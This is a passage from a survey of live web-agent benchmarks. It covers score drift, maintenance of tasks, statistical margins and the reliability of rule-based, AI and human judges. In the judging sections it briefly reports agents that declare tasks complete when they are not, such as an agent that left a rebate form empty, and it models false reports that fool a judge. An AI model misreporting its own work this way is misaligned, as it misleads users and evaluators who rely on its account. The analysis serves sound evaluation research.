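Among the leading systems, Hark Handoff completed 293 tasks and Navigator n1.5 completed 292, so changing two verdicts could reverse their order. Blink, another browser agent, reports a perfect score after an evaluation by Careerflow. Task length also no longer predicts failure among the leading systems. Hark Handoff completed every easy and hard task, and all seven of its failures were on medium ones. Browser Use attributes its few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed. It has an interest in saying so, but a benchmark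 of live sites will always have some failures of this kind.

The tasks have changed too. According to the benchmark's dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, the maintainers replaced 36 tasks in November 2025 and ten more by early January 2026, aiming to keep the difficulty similar. An agent that failed all 46 old tasks and passed all the new ones would gain only about 15 points from the change. The best human-judged score has risen 36 points since Operator's 61.3%, so most of the improvement must come from the agents.

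One reason may be that agents now have more ways to act. Navigator n1.5 can run its own code on a page as well as click and type. In an example from Yutori, it collected information from a crowded page in 5 steps, compared with 22 when it could only use a mouse and keyboard. Mind2Web's three operations don't include running code, so a static test based on them would mark that action wrong even if it worked.

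Smaller open models still fail most tasks on Online-Mind2Web, so the benchmark can still measure their progress. *BrowserForge* (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recordings of agents at work. The smaller model's success rate rose from 25.7% to 33.3% and the larger one's from 29.3% to 38.0%, as scored by WebJudge-7B, a small automatic judge. The larger model narrowly beat GUI-Libra-8B, which scored 36.7% with the same judge.

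Online-Mind2Web may now be more useful for measuring the speed of the leading systems. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model and an updated version of its Codex software completed tasks "on the Mind2Web benchmark" 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers have promised to revise the simple tasks once scores reach their limit.

### Harder live benchmarks

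Several research groups released more demanding live tests in 2026. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require work on several websites at once. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, in which the agent researches a subject online and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests such as choosing a backpack under $75 or finding a studio flat to rent.

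| Benchmark | Tasks | Best rate of full success |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 420, of which agents ran 198 | 8.0% |
| KNOWS | 110 | under 3% |
| EverydayBench | 77 | 54.5% |

The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A CAP task includes, on average, seven complex actions, such as dragging a map or setting a slider, and four items that the agent must read visually, such as a chart. The agent succeeds only if it meets every requirement. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eleven requirements would succeed in about 9% of tasks. At 95%, it would succeed in 57%.

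People also do badly under this rule. Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to twelve computer science graduate students, with an hour for each task. The students fully succeeded in 10.0%, and when they failed it was usually because they had missed one requirement in a long task. The best agent, Manus, reached 8.0%, about four fewer tasks out of 198. On partial credit, the Comet browser scored 48% and the students 35%. CAP therefore does not show that agents are worse than people at these tasks. Most of its agent results date from November and December 2025, before the systems that now lead on Online-Mind2Web.

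CAP also guards against the shortcut that worked on WebVoyager. Its judge checks the agent's claims against the pages the agent cites and treats the required interactions as essential, so an agent that guesses the answer or only runs a plain search should fail.

Results on KNOWS show a similar gap between full and partial success. One of its tasks is to prepare a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds, with sources, images and captions in specified places. The best agent fully completed at most three of the 110 tasks, while its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%, depending on the measure. Partial scores can overstate how useful an agent's work is. Gill and colleagues found that errors in layout or images could make a document unusable even when the agent had passed more than half of the other checks.

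EverydayBench, published in November 2026, has the most recent results. It accepts any outcome that meets criteria set in advance, and an AI judge scores the finished work, partly by checking claims against the web pages the agent cites. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of 77 tasks. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of runs passed. Even the high-scoring agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported.

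The agents in EverydayBench ran from a command line, so it tests whether an agent can use the live web to produce something useful, whether or not the agent clicks through websites. Odysseys, which Huang and colleagues describe as a test of longer tasks on live sites, is closer to a test of web navigation because it scores the agent's recorded actions and screenshots against a list of checkpoints.

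## How live scores change with time, place and chance

An agent that completes 60% of a live benchmark's tasks in March may complete 52% or 65% in June, even if its developer has changed nothing. The websites may have changed, or the tester may have run the agent from another country or treated crashed pages differently. Most agents also choose actions partly at random, so two runs on the same afternoon can end differently. A benchmark also contains a limited number of tasks, and other tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score.

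Four things can change an agent's live score on tasks such as renting a truck. The rental company may redesign its form, or show a cookie notice to visitors from Britain but not to Americans. The agent may pick the right truck in one run and the wrong one in the next. A benchmark with many rental tasks may also overstate the ability of an agent that happens to be good at them. More runs reduce the effect of the agent's randomness, more tasks reduce the effect of task selection, and fixed rules for running the test reduce the effect of operating conditions. Changes to the sites are the hardest to deal with, because testers don't control them.

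### Tasks that stop working

When Pan and colleagues adapted Mind2Web tasks for live testing in 2024, the recordings were about a year old. They left out every task that mentioned a date or time and drew 780 of the rest. Of these, 96 (12%) no longer worked because the sites had changed.

If tasks expired at a steady 12% a year, about 23% would be gone after two years. *An Illusion of Progress?* found far more at about that point, with 47% of 650 tasks invalid or outdated. Most of the difference probably comes from what the paper counted. Its sample came from all of Mind2Web, including tasks tied to dates, and a task with an outdated recording may still be possible by a new route.

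A static test can still use all 650 tasks, but it measures how well an agent handles the sites as they were in 2023. On a live site, an expired task counts as a failure for every agent.

Pan and colleagues ended up with 542 working tasks and built a system to maintain them. For each task, they stored a person's actions and details of the elements involved. Software replays these actions on the live site and reports any step that fails, and a person then checks the task. In three months, 7 tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another 11. The researchers deleted the 7 and annotated the 11 again, with about half as much human work per task as the first time.

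Those 18 repairs affected 3.3% of the tasks, or about 13% a year if the rate holds. If nobody made the repairs and every affected task counted as a failure, an agent that should score 60% would score about 52% after a year.

A scoring rule can also stop working while the task can still be completed. A rule that checks for a particular button fails when the site's designers move the button, even if the agent does everything right. Pan and colleagues therefore identify most of their key nodes by the page's web address and use page elements only where the address doesn't reflect the action.

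Newer benchmarks have their own maintenance rules:

- **Online-Mind2Web** keeps replacement tasks on the same websites where possible. According to its dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, the maintainers add a date to the ID of each new task to distinguish it from the old one.
- **KNOWS** tries to avoid the problem. Gill and colleagues chose information that appears on several sites and shouldn't depend on the date, and they have a policy for finding and fixing outdated tasks. They decided against saved copies of pages because these would limit the sources an agent could find.
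- ***Mind2Web 2***, a benchmark of long web-search tasks, publishes a log of changes made since its release.

Replacing tasks keeps a benchmark the same size, but nobody knows how earlier agents would have done on the new tasks. Deleting tasks avoids this problem if developers have published a result for every task, because anyone can then recalculate the old scores on the remaining tasks. With the dated IDs in Online-Mind2Web, readers can also compare two agents on only the tasks that both attempted.

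### Answers that go out of date

A task can remain possible while its correct answer changes. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on EverydayBench by having their AI judge score the same agents' answers to all 77 tasks promptly, after 20 days and after 30 days. The mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% and then to 61.4%.

The agents had not done anything different, but the judge reads the cited pages as they are on the day of judging, so a price that was correct in the first week counts against the agent if the shop has since changed it. Random variation in the judge is too small to explain the fall in scores. When the researchers had the judge score another set of answers five times, the results ranged only from 85.5% to 86.3%.

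A delay in judging can lower an agent's score by more than the gap between many competing agents. An outdated answer is less useful to someone who acts on it a month later, but a score that penalizes it should be understood as measuring the answer's age as well as the agent's quality.

Huang and colleagues also ran three agents afresh, 30 days apart, and judged the results promptly each time. All three used OpenAI's Codex software. Scores did not decline systematically, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the pairwise orderings stayed the same.

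This is good evidence that a ranking of agents can stay the same through a month of changes to the web. But it covers only three agents, whose scores differed from each other by much more than they changed between runs, so it doesn't show that closely matched agents would keep their order. The tasks also let agents choose their own sources, so one broken website affects scores less than it would in a test that requires a particular site.

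### An audit of WebVoyager

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, examined how much the rules of a live test can vary. Most of them work at Emergence AI, which makes a web agent called Agent-E. Two annotators independently checked all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the researchers compared how developers had run the benchmark. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the wording of the tasks and six in how people ran them, and built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks.

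| Shortcoming | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No required website | A lasagna recipe from any site could count | Name the site, and fail answers found elsewhere |
| Ambiguous wording | "Book" a hotel when the agent only has to find one | Say "find" |
| Fixed dates | A hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024 | Calculate the dates on the day of the test |
| Dependence on the time of day | Locksmiths "open now" in Texas City | Ask for those open at 10 a.m. |
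| Very easy tasks | The world record for the men's 100 metres | Substitute tasks that need more browsing |
| Location | ESPN hides some sports from some visitors | Run from a US internet address |
| CAPTCHAs and outages | Some developers count them as failures, others don't say | Allow help or a retry only for outside causes |
| Different judging methods | People, AI models or a mixture | Have two people review every run |
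| Subjective success | What counts as a "high-rated" recipe | Write criteria for each task |
| Dropped and altered tasks | Each developer decides which to remove | Remove dead tasks for everyone and update old scores |
| Thin reporting | Only a success rate | Publish completion times and recordings |

More than 75 of the original tasks are affected by fixed dates, which developers have to change before a test. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date, while Browser Use moved the years forward by one. The choice affects difficulty, because an agent often has to click through a calendar one month at a time. If each click has a 98% chance of working, an agent reaches a page eight months ahead only 85% of the time.

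Emergence WebVoyager generates its dates with a script. In the Bali example, the agent must find a hotel for a stay from 20 to 24 days after the test. Every agent needs to move the calendar forward by at most a month or so, whenever the test takes place.

Developers have also removed different tasks. Skyvern, another browser agent, left out 8, Convergence left out 3 and Browser Use left out 55. Google did not say how many it removed when testing its agent Project Mariner, nor did OpenAI for Operator. Akkil and colleagues say many of the tasks Browser Use called impossible were only difficult, but Browser Use gives examples that do sound impossible, such as tasks asking for prices Apple's site doesn't show.

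Later tests suggest that Browser Use did not remove too many tasks. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a small Microsoft model for operating a browser, removed about 48 tasks as impossible and updated the dates in another 50. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also removed 55, but it used a version of Browser Use's software and may have started from Browser Use's list.

A changed task can be harder to notice than a removed one, because the number of tasks stays the same. One WebVoyager task asks for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating. Skyvern lowered this to at least 4.5 stars, so the agent does not have to search several pages of results.

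### Where the agent runs

Websites often show different pages to visitors from different countries. Akkil and colleagues mention Amazon, which changes its language, and the cookie notices that European law requires. Only three of the 11 WebVoyager results they compared came with a stated location, two from India and one from the United States.

To measure the effect of location, Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries, and with different software, on their 104 live test tasks.

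| Location | System | Browser | Key nodes reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Windows | Chrome | 40.2% | 16.5% |
| United States | Windows | Firefox | 42.1% | 20.2% |
| United States | Linux | not clearly stated | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Singapore | Windows | Chrome | 42.3% | 21.2% |
| United Kingdom | Windows | Chrome | 23.6% | 8.7% |

The agent did much worse when run from the United Kingdom, where it reached fewer than a quarter of the key nodes and took more than twice as many steps for each one. This gap is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Pan and colleagues don't explain it, but cookie notices or redirection to British versions of the sites are plausible causes. A poor connection on the day could also have contributed.

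The other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recommend Windows with Chrome or Firefox, in the United States or Singapore, but their results give little reason to prefer Windows to Linux or one of these browsers to the other. The evidence for keeping the location fixed is much stronger.

### When a page fails to load

Live tests also differ in how they treat failures that the agent didn't cause. WebVoyager's creators tried to avoid sites that show CAPTCHAs, but some of the 15 sites, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show them. Agent-E's developers counted these cases as failures. Akkil and colleagues let a person deal with a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. They also allow a retry after an outage, but not after the agent's own errors, including bugs in its software.

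*Fara-7B* uses a similar rule. If the connection drops or a page takes too long to load, the test starts again in a fresh browser. If the agent finishes with a wrong answer or runs out of steps, the result stands.

These rules make comparisons fairer, but they also remove faults that users will meet. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, argue that benchmarks with perfect connections "give a false sense of reliability." Their tool, WAREX, sits between the agent and the website and introduces faults into the traffic. It simulates a network fault by delaying the page by ten seconds and showing an error page, and a server fault by returning the standard internal error message.

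They tested an agent on each of three benchmarks (WebArena, WebVoyager and a set of imitation websites called REAL), using GPT-4o throughout. In some runs, they also told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network fault | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
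| Network fault, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server fault | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server fault, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

On WebVoyager, a short instruction restored almost all of the lost performance. The agent could do the tasks but did not respond to an error page as a person would. A test that restarts after every connection error would miss this weakness. The instruction helped less on WebArena, and on REAL it did not help with network faults.

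Delaying the code that makes pages interactive had little effect on WebVoyager but did more harm on the imitation sites. Kara and colleagues attribute the difference to live pages having more scripts, so delaying a few matters less.

WAREX measures how faults affect an agent's performance, but not how often faults occur. If 5% of tasks met a network fault and the agent performed on these as it did in the experiment, its WebVoyager score would fall from 42% to 40%. Two tests with slightly different connections could therefore differ by a couple of points. Reporting one score with a stable connection and another with a known rate of faults would be more informative than leaving the rate to chance.

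### Operator's two scores

When Akkil and colleagues tested Operator under their revised rules, it completed 68.6% of the tasks. OpenAI had reported 87.0% on WebVoyager in January 2025. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for 68.6% on 535 tasks is about 4 points.

The agent itself is probably not the main reason for the lower score. OpenAI ran its test in Operator's own browser because the model relies on visible controls such as the search bar and back button (*CUA eval extra information*, 2025). Akkil and colleagues also used Operator. OpenAI may have updated it between the tests, but an update would more likely have raised the score than lowered it.

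The two tests may have been run only a few months apart. An example in *Emergence WebVoyager* suggests this, as it uses hotel dates that the paper's script would have produced on April 30, 2025. Some sites will have changed in that time, and some may have become stricter with automated visitors. But the researchers had just checked and rewritten the tasks, so few of them should have been out of date.

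The protocols differed much more. Akkil and colleagues replaced about 15% of the original tasks, which they considered too easy, with harder ones. If Operator had completed all the easy tasks in OpenAI's test and then failed every replacement, its score would have fallen from 87% to 72%, still above 68.6%. If it had completed half of the replacements, they would explain only 7 or 8 points of the 18-point gap. This calculation is rough because OpenAI left out an unknown number of tasks and the revised benchmark weights the sites differently.

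Under the revised rules, an agent also fails if it finds the answer on the wrong site, and two researchers reviewed each result against written criteria. Either could account for much of the remaining gap. Results ranged from 100% on Apple to 35% on Booking, so changing the mix of tasks can also have a large effect on the overall score.

Liu and colleagues list a score of 70.9% from the *Fara-7B* tests for a preview of OpenAI's computer-use model. That test used 595 of the original tasks, so the harder replacements can't explain why the score was so far below 87%. The gap is still hard to interpret, because the preview may have been a weaker agent than Operator in that set-up. It scored 42.9% on Online-Mind2Web, where Operator had scored 61.3% with human judges.

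The difference in protocol is the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but nobody has run the same version of Operator under both protocols in the same week. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a high score for its own agent, and Emergence AI has one in a realistic or low score for a competitor's. It is best to treat the two scores as measuring different things, rather than treating one as a correction of the other.

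### The same agent, run again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a different word can lead to a different click. The table shows how much scores varied when Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each. It gives the average share of tasks completed and the standard deviation, which measures how far a run typically falls from the average.

| Model | Tasks completed | Standard deviation, in points |
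|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.1% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 18.3% | 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 17.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 1.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 13.4% | 1.6 |

GPT-4's lead is fairly secure on these tasks, but the order of the next three models is uncertain. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.8 points, about half of DeepSeek-V2's standard deviation, so another set of runs could easily put GPT-3.5 ahead.

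Small changes to an agent's design can be just as hard to assess. Pan and colleagues found that Mixtral completed 17.3% of tasks when prompted to reason before each action and 19.2% without that prompting. They suggest that weaker models don't benefit from it, but the difference is less than half of Mixtral's standard deviation.

How many runs would settle such a question? *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates this for coding agents, which write and repair software. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, both in points, then the number of runs needed for each agent is about

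15.7 × σ² / δ²

With the paper's median standard deviation of 1.5, it takes 9 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. With Mixtral's standard deviation of 4.0 on live sites, even a five-point improvement would take about 10. Most developers of web agents report one run or an average of three, which is enough to detect large improvements but not small ones.

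Averages also hide how consistent an agent is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another paper on coding agents, recommends two further measures, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it completes every time.

Two hypothetical agents both complete half of their tasks on average. Agent A always completes the same 40% of tasks, always fails another 40%, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Agent B has an even chance on every task. Over three attempts, A completes 57.5% of the tasks at least once (its pass@3) and 42.5% every time, while B completes 87.5% at least once and 12.5% every time. Most users would prefer A, because they would learn which tasks to give it. B's higher pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three attempts worked.

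### How many tasks are enough

Even an agent that behaved identically in every run would have an uncertain score, because a benchmark includes only some of the tasks people might want done. If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is widest when an agent's success rate is 50%. For 300 tasks it is 5.7 points, so an agent that scores 50% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 56%.

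| Tasks | Example | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | EverydayBench | ±11 points | ±16 points |
| 90 | SeeAct's live test | ±10 | ±15 |
| 104 | Mind2Web-Live test set | ±10 | ±14 |
| 300 | Online-Mind2Web | ±6 | ±8 |
| 643 | WebVoyager | ±4 | ±5 |

The last column assumes that the two agents' results are unrelated. When both agents attempt the same tasks, the margin of error is usually narrower, because tasks that both complete or both fail don't show which agent is better. Suppose two agents attempt the same 300 tasks and their results differ on 45, of which the first agent completes 30 and the second 15. The first agent leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points instead of 8. Others can calculate this margin only if developers publish the result for each task.

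More runs reduce the margin less than one might expect. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of completing task i. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the randomness within tasks, and let V be the variance of pᵢ, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. After K runs of n tasks, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

Increasing K reduces only W's contribution to the margin. For Agent A, W is 0.05 and V is 0.20. With 300 tasks, its margin is 5.7 points after one run and 5.3 after three, and it would still be 5.1 with unlimited runs. Repeated runs still help when comparing two agents on the same tasks, but they can't replace a larger set of tasks.

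Tasks on the same website are less informative than tasks on different ones, because an agent that can't operate a site's calendar will fail many of that site's tasks. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per site and ρ measures how strongly results on the same site are correlated. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site and Online-Mind2Web has about two. If ρ were 0.1, WebVoyager's 643 tasks would be equivalent to about 124 independent ones, and Online-Mind2Web's 300 to about 268. WebVoyager would then give a less precise estimate of performance across the web, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for Online-Mind2Web.

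### What averaging can and can't do

This variation may help show how useful an agent is, because users also meet redesigned pages, slow connections and unlucky runs. That is a good reason to include such conditions in a test. A single run shows only one version of what users face, so it also makes sense to average over many runs, preferably on several days and in several places.

Averaging repeated runs doesn't make scores from different dates comparable. It reduces the effect of the agent's randomness, but runs from the same week all use the websites as they are that week. If the sites have become harder since another agent was tested six months earlier, even a hundred runs won't separate that change from the difference between the agents. Liu and colleagues ran every model three times and kept all their runs within the same period because scores can drift as sites change.

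The same problem affects any test of how well an agent copes with changes to websites. *TimeWarp* points out that important changes happen over long periods, so researchers would have to repeat the test for months or years. The correct answers may change along with the design, and a lower score would not show which change caused it.

Rerunning an older agent alongside the new one partly corrects for changes in the websites. Suppose an old agent scored 60% in January and a new one scores 66% in July. If the old agent scores only 55% when rerun in July, the sites have probably become harder, and the new agent's lead is closer to 11 points than 6. This works only while the old agent is available, and many agents depend on commercial models that their developers eventually withdraw.

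## How a live task is judged and how often the judge errs

Even with fixed tasks, a fixed location and repeated runs, a live score depends on who or what decides whether a run succeeded. The agent may take a route nobody recorded, so the judge has to rely on the run's web addresses, screenshots, list of actions and closing message from the agent. The judge may be a set of hand-written rules, an AI model or a person, and all three make mistakes.

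### Key nodes

WebCanvas, by Pan and colleagues, scores runs with rules that check for key nodes, the steps that every successful route includes. Its film task on Rotten Tomatoes has three key nodes: reaching the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity.

To write the rules, an annotator decides which of the recorded operations the task requires. If the page's web address shows the result of a required operation, the rule checks the address. If it doesn't, the rule checks which element the agent clicked or what text it entered. An address or text passes if it matches exactly, contains a required string, or has a meaning that a language model judges to be right, depending on the rule. A clicked element must match exactly.

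| Task | What the rule checks | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Find limo parking with free wi-fi on Yelp | Web address | A filter setting in the address includes "WiFi.free" |
| Add all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to a Steam cart | Clicked element | Its path in the page's tree is identical |
| Find a large Uniqlo store in Washington | Text entered | A model decides that it means Washington, D.C. |

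The Uniqlo rule includes the annotator's interpretation of the task. The instruction says only "Washington", but an agent that searched Washington State would fail.

The 542 tasks have 4.5 key nodes on average, compared with 8.4 recorded steps, so the agent has much more freedom than in a static test. Checking only the last node would be simpler, but Pan and colleagues found that reaching it proved the task complete in only 46 of their 104 test tasks. The last node often doesn't show whether the agent met earlier requirements. In the truck task, for example, a click on "Select Truck" doesn't show whether the agent entered the right zip code. One check would be enough if the site put the zip code and pick-up time in the final page's address, but many sites don't, and an outside tester can't look in the company's database instead.

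A site redesign can break a rule. The Steam rule looks for the button inside the second box of a named block, so it would reject a correct click if Steam added a box above that one. The Yelp rule would also reject a correct action if Yelp renamed its filter setting.

Rules can also be wrong from the start if annotators overlook a valid route and mark an unnecessary step as essential. Pan and colleagues dropped 142 tasks that were ambiguous or had no clear key nodes, so the remaining tasks favour goals with obvious milestones. Fixed rules can't handle a request such as booking a flight to Hawaii if the weather looks good, because the right outcome depends on the forecast.

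Two people reviewed each task's key nodes before any agent had run, so the review checked the rules but not how well they judge finished runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* considers key-node evaluation unreliable because sites change. The closest evidence on finished runs comes from *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), where programmed checkpoints for computer applications agreed with people on 84.0% of 400 runs. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined arose because the checks could not read part of the program's state or did not cover every requirement.

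### WebVoyager's judge and the agent's own answer

He et al. used GPT-4V to judge whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. They compared its verdicts with those of three people on 300 tasks.

| Screenshots shown | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
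| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the people each pass about 59% of runs, they would agree on about 52% by chance, so 85.3% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The three people had the same kappa among themselves before they discussed their verdicts.

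The choice of judge also affected which agent came first. He et al. ran their agent with three different models and had each model judge all the runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each judge marked as successful.

| Judge | Agent run by GPT-4V | Agent run by Claude 3 Opus | Agent run by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
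| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 |

Every model ranked itself first. The two GPT models led by less than two points, which could be chance, but Claude 3 Opus led by more than six.

A more serious weakness is that the judge reads the agent's final answer but not its list of actions. Agents sometimes report success on tasks they haven't completed. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to track a customer's rebate. It opened the tracking page, left the form empty and declared the task finished.

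*An Illusion of Progress?* attributes much of the judge's low agreement with people on Online-Mind2Web to false reports of this kind. Agreement averaged 73.9% when the judge used GPT-4o and 78.7% when it used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It fell sharply on Operator's longest runs, where the judge had to process too many screenshots.

### WebJudge's three stages

The same researchers designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. It ignores the final answer and works in three stages:

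1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For the truck task, these might be the zip code, the pick-up time, the lowest rate and the selection of a truck.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and gives a verdict.

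With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, seven percentage points more than WebVoyager's judge did with the same model. Its agreement stayed fairly high even when Operator took 80 steps.

| Agent | Success, human judges | Success, WebJudge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
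| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |

WebJudge and the human evaluators disagree on 14.3% of runs, but their success rates differ by only 3.8 points on average because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. WebJudge scored all six agents too low with o4-mini and too high with GPT-4o, by 7.8 points on average for GPT-4o. Changing the judge's model can therefore raise or lower an agent's score by ten points with no change to the agent.

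### From judging errors to a reported score

Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and b the share of failed runs that it accepts. The reported success rate is

R = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The reported score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 52%.

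This judge classifies 84% of runs correctly. A more lenient judge that accepts 95% of successes and 32.5% of failures also classifies 84% correctly, but it would report a 70% success rate for the same agent. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

WebJudge's published figures illustrate the formula. Its verdicts on SeeAct differed from human verdicts on 44 of 300 runs, and it passed two fewer runs than people did, which means 21 wrong passes and 23 missed successes. It therefore accepted 75% of SeeAct's successes and 10% of its failures. The same calculation for Claude Computer Use 3.7 gives 76% and 10%. Although these rates are nearly the same, the judge's score was 0.7 points too low for SeeAct and 9 points too low for Claude, because Claude had more successes for the judge to miss. With these error rates, the judge's score is right only when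 an agent's true success rate is about 29%.

If a and b are the same for two agents, their ranking stays the same but the gap between their scores shrinks by a factor of a − b. With a = 80% and b = 10%, a true gap of ten points is measured as seven. The order can change when the error rates differ. Suppose a second agent truly completes only 45% of tasks but writes such convincing false reports that the judge accepts 40% of its failures. It would score 58% and appear to beat the agent that completes 60%.

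### Rules and AI judges on the same runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was built to measure these errors. It contains 1,302 runs by agents based on four language models, on tasks from five benchmarks, of which only AssistantBench uses public websites. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs as successes or failures, and when two of them labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

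The table gives precision, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, and recall (a in the formula), the share of real successes that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown a text version of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, shown the final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |

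No AI judge in the study reached 70% precision overall, so even for the best judge, nearly a third of the accepted runs were failures. The rules wrongly accepted fewer runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones.

The rules often marked runs as failures because of how the answer was worded. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an agent's full sentence naming the park. AI judges tended to accept the agent's account instead. Another task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal.

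Both kinds of judge could also rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the rules, 29.5% to 25.6%, and the GPT-4o judge, 52.6% to 50.0%. With at most 100 tasks per agent, a few verdicts can reverse such a ranking.

*An Illusion of Progress?* later ran WebJudge on the same collection. With o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision, about the same as the rules, but it was so strict that its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average.

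### Recorded failures that were not failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench's public recordings and 57 from OSWorld, the desktop sandbox. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run separately. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then labelled 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

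| Benchmark | Failures checked | Success rejected by the checker | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's rules rejected good answers, as with Acadia. On AssistantBench's live tasks, agents ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs they could not pass, which better answer-matching would not fix. For example, a search for a restaurant ended in an error at DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA at Google.

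WorkArena's checks look up specific records in the business software the agent used. The audit found no errors by these checks in 24 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out an error rate of around 10%. The samples for the other web benchmarks are just as small, and WebArena's true error rate could be from about 10% to 42%.

The auditors also made mistakes. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% (Claude) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

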